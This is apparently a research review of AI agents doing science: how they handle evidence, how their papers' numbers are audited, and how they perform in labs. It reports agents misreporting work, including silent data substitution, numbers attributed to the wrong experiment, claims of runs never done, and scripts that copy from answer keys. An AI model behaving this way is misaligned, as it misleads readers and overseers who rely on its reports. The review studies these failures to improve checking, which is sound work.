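The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. One agent noticed that the gene it needed was absent from the dataset but chose it anyway, calling it "the only option left".

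The agents followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The more capable models weren't more likely to follow the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 59% of runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 72%.

Using the same models, Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless labels. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. The agents could already analyze the data, but what they remembered about the genes seems to have overridden the evidence.

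In another test, Zhang and Li added "insufficient data" as an answer option. When the evidence was missing, the new option more than halved the credit Claude agents earned for the original answer, and it did not lower their accuracy on intact data. So the agents had often failed to act on a problem partly because the format gave them no suitable way to do so. These were short tasks with fixed options, so the effect on a long research project could be smaller.

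### Is the model or the harness at fault?

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the model because the same ones appeared in all eight agents. But they never ran the same model in two harnesses. Six models used Claude Code, GPT-5 mini used Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash used Gemini CLI. The agents also followed the same six stages, with a self-review that couldn't block the report. These common instructions could have caused the same failures even in quite different models.

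A fairer comparison runs each model in more than one harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models and two harnesses. Its more than 25,000 runs covered eight scientific areas, including simulating materials and identifying unknown chemicals. In a statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of harness for 1.5%.

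This is better evidence that the model matters more, but the two harnesses were very similar. Both ran the tools that the model requested and returned the results, and they differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests. Neither forced the model to revise a conclusion after a failed test, so the 1.5% figure can't show how much a harness with a real checking step would help.

Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through an earlier successful run. On tasks such as predicting the properties of materials, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they were given nearly the whole solution. This is evidence that the model is to blame, since useful context alone didn't fix the problem.

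The researchers examined how agents used evidence in a sample of runs. In 68% of these runs, agents ignored at least one result they had gathered, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The second figure is hard to interpret because an agent that is right the first time has nothing to revise. All the sampled runs used the same harness, so it is unclear whether agents would behave the same way in another. The models were also old by late 2026: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

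The results suggest that tight scope may help because when the steps are known in advance, an agent can often succeed without changing its mind. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on tasks with a well-defined procedure, compared with 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, but they were much more successful at the procedural tasks. Success also fell as the researchers broadened the tasks within each area, while the agents' reasoning habits stayed much the same. But the broader tasks were usually harder too, with more candidate chemicals or more complex molecules, so greater freedom may not have caused the drop.

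AutoResearchEval can't settle this question, because its open-ended and scored tasks cover different areas of science, and agents could search the web only in the open-ended ones.

### Four ideas and three failures

Trehan and Chopra's four attempts show in more detail how plans change under pressure. Their agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate the research, and Claude Code to write and run most of the programs.

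| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Train players of the card game Hanabi to adapt to unfamiliar partners' signals | Failed: the agent produced only simplified prototypes |
| Train a planner together with a model that predicts uncertain outcomes | Failed: the agent replaced the planner, and the test was too easy |
| Train a model of an environment to preserve meaningful features instead of exact pixels | Failed: the existing method used for comparison did not work |
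| Detect attempts to trick a chatbot by checking whether its answers are inconsistent | Completed: the detector failed, and a paper explained why |

Some of the drift seems to have come from the models favoring software familiar from their training data. In the Hanabi project, the agent kept installing an unmaintained game library despite instructions to use another. When an unrelated error appeared, it attributed the error to the replacement library and switched back.

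In the project on meaningful features, a similar habit led to a series of failures. The instructions mentioned "modern ML practices", and the agent took this as a reason to rebuild the existing method, Dreamer, in PyTorch instead of the original's library. The new version had several incompatibilities, and it passed zeros in place of rewards, so one component had nothing to learn from. It performed 95% below Dreamer's established level, which made any comparison with the new idea meaningless.

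The plan for that project was also wrong before any code failed. It relied on training the system from a fixed set of recordings, but Dreamer needs to learn by acting in its environment, so better debugging alone wouldn't have saved the experiment.

Trehan and Chopra can only infer that training data caused the agents' preference for familiar tools. Zhang and Li's experiment with gene names is stronger evidence for this kind of explanation, because removing a familiar cue changed what the agents did.

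Failing code led the agent in the planner project to switch to a simpler method when it hit its computing limits. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training program sent it many at once, which caused errors and made training extremely slow. The agent treated the delay as a fault in the design, so a practical problem changed the research question.

The replacement kept part of the original idea, since the agent still trained the planning and prediction components together. But the agent tested it in a simple game where both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe, so the experiment couldn't show whether either was better. The agent also ran it with only one seed.

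Lost context caused smaller departures that built up over time. The coding agent made up values for settings that the plan already specified. It also misremembered functions it had written earlier, which led to errors and mismatched measurements. Trehan and Chopra added a permanent settings file and made the agent write a log after each session. Both helped, but the growing number of files also became hard to manage.

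A separate evaluation agent flagged problems in two of the projects, but only after the experiments, when it was too late to save the work. It reported that the planner's name no longer described the method, and it gave the project on meaningful features a low rating for how closely it followed its plan.

In the project on tricking chatbots, a failed result led to a better research question. The detector relied on the assumption that a model would give inconsistent answers when someone tried to trick it, but it missed 85–98% of harmful prompts. A revision agent then changed the goal from building a detector to finding out why this one failed. The main explanation was that well-trained models often refuse in almost identical words, and the detector treated that consistency as a sign that the prompt was harmless. Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid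 submissions.

The change of question was justified because it responded to evidence. It also shows that an agent can revise its plan when the harness includes a revision step, although this is a single case and people helped. Trehan and Chopra chose the idea partly because it was easier to carry out, and they had to point out meaningless outputs that the agents missed. They ended most failed experiments themselves instead of sending them to the revision agent, so it is unclear whether that agent could have rescued the other projects.

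## Auditing the numbers in agent papers

Most readers of an agent's paper see only the paper. They can judge whether its argument makes sense, but they can't tell whether a reported accuracy of 82.3% came from the experiment described, a different experiment or no experiment at all. To find out, someone has to trace the number through the run record.

### What the finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests to catch faults in two systems that write whole papers, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", decides whether a row of colored shapes is acceptable. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

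For one trap, the researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no sound method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist-v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs, including three perfect scores. In these runs and one other, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up examples, but it had not looked at the test answers. Its papers sometimes left out the substitution. Agent Laboratory substituted data in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. Its scores in those runs were 66% and 71%, which would have given a reader no reason for suspicion.

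Another trap tested how the systems choose which result to report. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and have a language model pick the best. Luo and colleagues gave the model five finished versions, then the same five with their test scores reversed. Test scores should not influence this choice, so reversing them should not have changed which version the model picked.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, true scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
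|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The developers had given the selection step access to the test scores, so both systems chose partly by test score and then reported that same score. This inflates the score in the same way as keeping the best of many runs. An agent could therefore follow its harness faithfully and still publish an inflated result.

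The systems did not seem to choose measures to make their results look better. When the instructions listed two equally valid measures in one particular order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, including ten where the second would have looked better.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could catch such problems. For each of four flaws, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

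| What the reviewer model saw | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model detected flaws about as well as chance. It did much better with the records, but some of the flaws were planted, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. For example, the researchers edited code so that the training data included the test set, then changed the logs to match.

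False alarms are also a problem. If one project in ten had a given flaw, only 22% of the projects this reviewer flagged for it would have it. A newer model might do better, but at these rates a person would still have to check every flagged project.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of 15 follow-up studies, released the working files behind all 135 submissions. Its AI judge had failed 114 of the submissions on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 of the judge's judgments, four per submission, to see which criteria the submissions had failed.

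| Integrity criterion | Share of checks that failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The paper claims only work that the agent did | 26% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No results typed directly into the code | 1% |

Most failures were mismatches between what a paper reported and what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine.

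The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, 158 came from the result the paper described. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, measure or run. The last six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers found that misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

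Some of the mix-ups are easy to recognize. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to its new method. A third reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the files contained 1.57 only as a time in seconds.

Searching the agent's files for a number, the obvious way to check it, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search finds it. The files also contain so many values that nearly any number matches something. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the final digits of 1,351 reported numbers, for example changing 0.4583 to 0.4590. Of these deliberately wrong values, 87% still matched an entry.

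That result casts some doubt on the 81% figure. An invented number would probably have matched something in the files by chance, so the person tracing it could have classed it as misattributed. Chance doesn't explain all the matches, since with large data dumps excluded, 91% of the unsupported numbers had a match, compared with 72% of the altered ones. The mix-ups between a baseline and a new method also look like real misattribution. Still, the true share of misattributed numbers is probably lower than 81%, and the share of invented ones is probably higher than the six missing numbers suggest.

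The tracing was fairly reliable. Two members of the research team independently labeled 48 of the numbers. They agreed on 94% after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks where a number came from. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. One of the quantum-physics papers stated that an entropy, a measure of how strongly two halves of a system are linked, rises to 0.8749 bits. The program checks this claim in five steps:

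1. Extract the claim. The program takes the number and the surrounding words, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or dates.
2. Find candidate sources. It searches the result files for values that round to 0.8749, ignoring the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes. Two entries match.
3. Compare the context. It scores how many words each entry's label shares with the text around the claim. The best entry is 0.87487, with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and it scores 0.38. The minimum is 0.12.
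4. Try nearby decoys. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, from 0.8739 to 0.8759. None of them scores as high as the real one.
5. Certify the claim or pass it to a person. This claim passed both tests, so the program certifies it.

The score in the third step is

shared words / (√(different words in the claim and label combined) × √(words around the claim))

If the text around a claim has twelve meaningful words and the label has five, one shared word gives a score of 0.07 and two give 0.15. Two shared words can therefore be enough for a match, and the label for a result from a neighboring experiment may well share two words with the correct label.

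The decoys control for coincidental matches. In a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels, almost any number would have a plausible match, so a match alone is weak evidence.

Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a network that compresses its input. The number appears 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match, a training setting, scored 0.11, so the program left the claim for a person, who traced the number and confirmed that it belonged to something else.

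Across all 211 hand-traced numbers, the program did as follows:

| | Right source | Wrong source or none |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

When the program certifies a number, it is right 92% of the time (78 of 85). The researchers included extra certified numbers in the sample to measure this rate precisely. Without them, the program would certify only 23% of the numbers.

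Most of the numbers that the program didn't certify (80 of 126) had the right source, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that a number is false. The program often misses correct numbers when one sentence reports several results, because the extra words weaken the match. It also misses them when the files have vague labels. A certificate shows only that a number came from the stated experiment, which may itself be badly designed.

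Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized more of the correctly sourced numbers than the program did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's seven. The two methods work well together. In a set of numbers not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were right.

The researchers also ran the program on 99 whole submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8–17% from each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the hand-traced sample the program had found about half of the correct numbers for Sol and about half for the other agents.

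That argument is weak, because the researchers had fixed the share of certified numbers in the sample. To certify 76% of Astra's numbers, the program must find well over half of the correct ones, but overall it finds about a third. Astra may simply label its files more clearly. Differences in labeling could also explain why Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the judge's integrity checks although the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The researchers suggest instead that the judge, which applied only two or three traceability checks per paper, may have looked at a few headline numbers and missed errors elsewhere.

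### What a different judge would have decided

The benchmark's headline failure rate depends on one AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which also competed as an agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, criteria and scoring code. The table shows the average share of integrity checks that submissions failed under each judge.

| Agents from | Submissions | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
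|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so favoritism by the official judge is less likely to explain OpenAI's lead. But the second judge passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while the official judge passed six. Both gave much the same verdicts when they regraded papers, so the gap reflects different standards rather than random variation.

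A submission must pass every integrity check, so a small difference in strictness between judges has a large effect on how many pass. Each submission faced about 18 checks. The second judge failed roughly one fewer per submission, which doubled the number of submissions that passed.

Across the whole benchmark, 84% of submissions failed on integrity. If the two judges disagreed at the same rate on the other 105 submissions, the second judge would fail about 62%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but most submissions would fail under either judge.

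The second judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, possibly because it favored models from its own developer, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The second judge also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason the judges disagreed. Nobody examined the disputed checks to find out which judge was right.

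### Deceit, misattribution and missing records

*Into the Unknown* failed most papers on integrity, while Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in the shadow evaluations. The results differ partly because *Into the Unknown*'s benchmark counted every mismatch, deliberate or not.

To show deceit, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent knew, such as Fable 5's own remark in InnovationEval that it was fishing for better results. A mismatch between a paper and its files isn't enough, because an agent could copy a standard deviation into a column of averages either by mistake or on purpose.

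The shadow agents also had less opportunity to mix up numbers, because they wrote code to regenerate every result in their papers and a single script to run it all.

Missing records are a separate problem, since a number with no recorded source may be correct, but an outsider can't check it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that some of the six numbers in this group came from earlier publications. Others seem to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

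Misattribution doesn't account for all the failures. The hand-traced sample can't show that fabrication is rare, because it included decimals but left out whole numbers, and claims about how much work an agent did usually involve whole numbers, such as ten seeds or 400 rounds of training. Lee and colleagues found claims of work that the agent had not done in half of the 135 submissions.

Careless mistakes should weaken a paper's conclusions about as often as they strengthen them. If most of the 47 misattributed numbers made the new method look better, carelessness would be a poor explanation, even if the logs contained no statement of intent.

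Readers can ignore the question of intent, but developers need to know whether the agent misattributed a number or invented it, because the two problems need different fixes. Developers can prevent many mix-ups by having software insert each number into the paper directly from a result file. The agent could still choose the wrong entry, but a reader could follow the link to the file and see the mistake. However, an agent willing to deceive could write false result files.

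### Who pays for the checking

The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, or about 14 hours each, and the AI judge took 63 hours to grade them, or about 28 minutes each. A person would take much longer than the judge. The 99 submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues scanned contain an average of 147 numbers to trace. If their program settled a quarter of these and a person spent two minutes on each of the others, the person would need nearly four hours per paper, not counting the time to consider whether the experiments made sense.

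Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main burden of using an agent's report is this tracing, more than the reading. They want developers to measure "audit effort", the work a reader must do to verify the claims. They also want developers to measure how many claims link to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, and whether the report includes conflicting evidence.

Ding and colleagues found that most of the agent systems they surveyed came without seeds or run traces, so readers often can't trace the reported numbers. They call the difference between what agents claim and what outsiders can check the "verification gap". Their count of released records is more reliable than their figures on autonomy and novelty, because their two coders agreed more often about what a system had released. The survey focuses on computing research, where records are comparatively easy to share.

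Ding and colleagues propose a checklist of what developers should disclose, and Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code. Both proposals would shift some of the work of auditing from readers to the people who produce the papers. Reviewers would still have to examine the material. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

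For now, much of the responsibility for checking agents' work falls on the scientists who use them. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds AI research tools, interviewed 17 of these scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Several check an agent's answers against the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. The interviews also suggest that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. A program that traces numbers can't detect missing sources. Every number in a literature review could be correct even if the agent had ignored the studies that contradict its conclusion.

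The scientists were concerned about privacy, bias and who answers for the findings, as well as accuracy. They also asked who will be able to do the checking in future. One early-career biologist limits their use of AI while learning skills they hope to teach to students. Ai2 recruited the scientists through an existing network of researchers, so their views may not be typical.

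## Agents at work in research groups and AI companies

A benchmark lasts hours or days, and its designers prepare every task. Agents also work for weeks in laboratories and companies on whatever people there need. Observing this work can reveal things that a short test misses, such as whether agents correct one another and which jobs people trust them with.

In 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories worked this way for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, led the project. They released the results on November 19, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35.

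People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were expected to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by running code. As they worked, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them, which avoids much of the guesswork in tracing numbers to files afterward. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers weren't invented, but it doesn't show that the experiments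 were well designed.

### How often agents corrected themselves

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. This shows that agents can act on a problem they find, but not what share of their mistakes they caught, because nobody knows how many of the other 42 had something to correct. In Fei and colleagues' four-hour runs, most agents found a serious flaw in their own work and left the conclusion unchanged. The laboratory agents had more time and an audience of other agents, and either could explain the difference.

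The agents also published many failures, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. This suggests that rewards affect how honestly agents report, although there seems to have been no comparison community with different rewards.

Agents were worse at interpreting failures. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Suppose the bird program's wind filter adds 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 1 point. The gain isn't significant, but the filter could still add more than a point, so the test hasn't shown that it is useless. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Kosmos's data analysis was also far more accurate than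 its interpretation.

Correcting a mistake often takes more than one participant. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors in real experiments run by a person and several agents. The same participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of corrections. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The lead agent introduced the most errors, 45–61% of the total, and also caught many of its own.

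### Reviews with and without the code

In the last week of the twelve, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Its referees read only the text of a paper, and a test with 16 flawed drafts showed how little that could establish:

| Version of the paper | Referees raised the objection |
|---|---|
| Flawed draft | 11 of 16 |
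| Corrected version | 10 of 16 |

The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the referees were sometimes reasonable to repeat the objection. But an editor relying on them could hardly have told the two versions apart. The journal's agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

The editor did much better by reading code, which it started doing only because the referees' credits had run out. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each of three submissions:

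- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

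A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees could therefore tell serious problems from small ones to some extent, but about half of their major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion. These figures don't give the share of studies that were wrong, because several criticisms can concern the same paper.

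Running code seems to have made the reviews reliable. Luo and colleagues' comparison supports this, since their reviewer model also caught many more flaws when it had the logs and code. The journal's evidence is less controlled, because the editor read only three papers and the guest editor started from criticisms that text-only referees had already made.

### Rigorous papers with few new ideas

Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints from the same months. They received the full texts without author information and scored each paper on a 10-point scale.

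| Quality | Average lead of the agents' papers |
|---|---|
| Claims that fit the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. A good process may matter more than the agents, although the first laboratory also had the longest experience.

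The judges gave high marks for cautious claims, but the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Both could be right if human preprints overclaim even more. Or the judges may have rewarded careful wording, which agents produce easily, without being able to see whether the experiments justified it. The project also gives reason to distrust judges that read only text, since all 21 such set-ups it tested failed a basic check that used texts with their words scrambled.

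Removing the authors' names from a paper may not hide whether an agent or a person wrote it. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared research ideas from agents and people, reviewers flagged 86% of the agents' proposals as AI-generated. They also wrongly flagged 39% of the human papers, but a judge who preferred either kind could still often have favored it.

A second comparison, on continual learning, found a much larger gap in novelty. Continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

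| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also emphasizes the shortage of new concepts.

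This comparison is unfair to the agents because major conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all the human papers. But selection by reviewers probably can't explain the whole gap. If conferences accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, and none of the rejected papers introduced anything new, 29% of all submissions would still have introduced something, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. For fixes that beat the strongest method, the figures would be 24% and 11%. This calculation doesn't account for the weak projects that people drop before submitting, or for the agents receiving as much credit for a diagnosis that led nowhere as for a success.

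The community didn't build much on its own work, and its citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring. Wen and colleagues saw similar convergence among agents that started without assigned directions.

### Do agents' ideas cluster?

People gave the 936 agents their topics, which could partly explain the lack of variety. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had agents write 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power, without running any experiments. For each idea, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose something new. Most of the agents could also search for other papers from the same period.

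Tang and Yang compared ideas using a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The distance between two lists roughly measures how different the ideas are. For the bird program, removing sound below 450 hertz would be close to removing sound below 500 hertz, and using a recording's location to rule out species would be further from both.

| | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
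|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords a year later that appeared | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The agents' ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were in 11 of 12 fields (mathematics was the exception), and closer to the starting papers in all 12. The differences are statistically reliable, but not all are large. The difference in similarity is 7.5%, and some of it could come from writing style, since agents write proposals to a template and people write abstracts in many different ways.

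The other comparisons also favor people to some extent. The human papers in the second row each cite at least one of the five starting papers, but they may do so only in passing and be about something quite different. In the third row, the human papers come from the same year as the keywords, while the agents could search only earlier work. The last row measures human papers by their own citations. The agents' ideas haven't been written up as papers, so each idea gets the average citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. When Tang and Yang tested this method on human papers, it predicted their real citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.155.

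Language models extracted the keywords but didn't judge the quality of these ideas, so a preference for certain topics or polished writing couldn't directly raise an idea's score. The models also labeled whether each idea contained a new question or a new method. By these labels, 90.4% of ideas had a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new question. The figures depend on how broadly the model described each question, and Tang and Yang give no human figures for comparison.

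Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had a citation score close to the human level but proposed a narrower range of ideas than any of the others. A stronger model may therefore propose better but not more varied ideas. More elaborate harnesses, in which several agents debate or rank proposals, made only a modest difference to variety.

Newer comparisons have similar results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that language models concentrate on connecting existing areas and combining existing methods, while human papers start from a wider range of research gaps. In *IdeaTaste*, agents reached only 18% of the human level in matching the ideas that research communities pursue. An original idea might match nothing, so a low match isn't necessarily a fault, but the agents' ideas were also less diverse than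 the communities' own.

*IdeaTaste* also varied how much direction the agents received. When assigned a direction, four of the six models cited a wider range of papers than they did without one, up to three times as diverse as the human community's. Their ideas were less diverse than the human ones with or without an assigned direction.

### Better papers on well-studied subjects

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich lets agents do whole economics studies. An agent chooses a policy question, finds public data, analyzes it and writes the paper. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), the project had produced 912 papers, which competed in a tournament with 43 human papers from two leading journals. The human papers won 82.9% of these matches.

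An analysis of the tournament compared each paper's abstract with a large collection of economics abstracts to measure how crowded the literature on its subject was. Agents' papers did better in crowded areas, while human papers showed no significant pattern.

*HLER* (2026) explains that language models referee the tournament, and they might simply prefer familiar subjects. Human papers on familiar subjects showed no significant benefit, which is a reasonable but weak argument that this preference isn't the whole explanation. There were only about 43 human papers, all good enough for leading journals, so a real preference could easily have gone undetected. The lack of a significant result for people also doesn't show that the pattern for agents is different.

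If the referees aren't responsible, agents may do better in crowded areas because their models were trained on more examples of such work. Well-studied subjects also tend to have clean public data and standard methods, which would help any inexperienced researcher. Either way, established work narrows an agent's options even when nobody has written a detailed brief. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise found that agents did best when the procedure was already known.

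### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI tracks how often agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. Its November 2026 figures, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, cover tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need (estimated) | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
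| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to judge whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose actual outcome the system could find, and left out uncertain cases. Open-ended questions are less likely to have an outcome the system can find, so the figures probably describe mostly well-defined work. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

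OpenAI is measuring its own product and has an interest in showing progress, and the September post gives no error rate for the classifier. But the company also published unflattering details, including that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the post needed at least one human intervention.

Success rates can rise without agents getting better. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks from 19% to 51%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI cautions that the tasks may have changed. Benchmarks such as TasteVal, which gave 20 models the same tasks, are better evidence that the models have improved.

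Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. For August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These figures can't show the effect of tight scope. Monitoring a run is a narrow job, but serving code also has a clear test, which is whether it runs correctly and fast enough. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may give agents the monitoring they expect to go well and the serving code they have no time to write themselves.

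Usage records show more clearly which decisions people still make themselves. In OpenAI's September count, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. A plan takes fewer words than a program, so the count understates any planning agents do. But interviews also suggest that people still make these decisions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

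The researchers find agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The amount of work agents do is a poorer guide to their value. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much agent and chatbot output in June 2026 as in November 2025, a much larger increase than is plausible for research productivity.

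Some of OpenAI's output is public, so outsiders can follow what happens to it after release. The day after the company released its 372 mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Torres also notes that the theorem stated in one of the company's preprints differs from the version Lean checked. Three withdrawals out of 372 is a small share, but more results may be wrong, since people had understood almost none of the proofs at release.

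Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.
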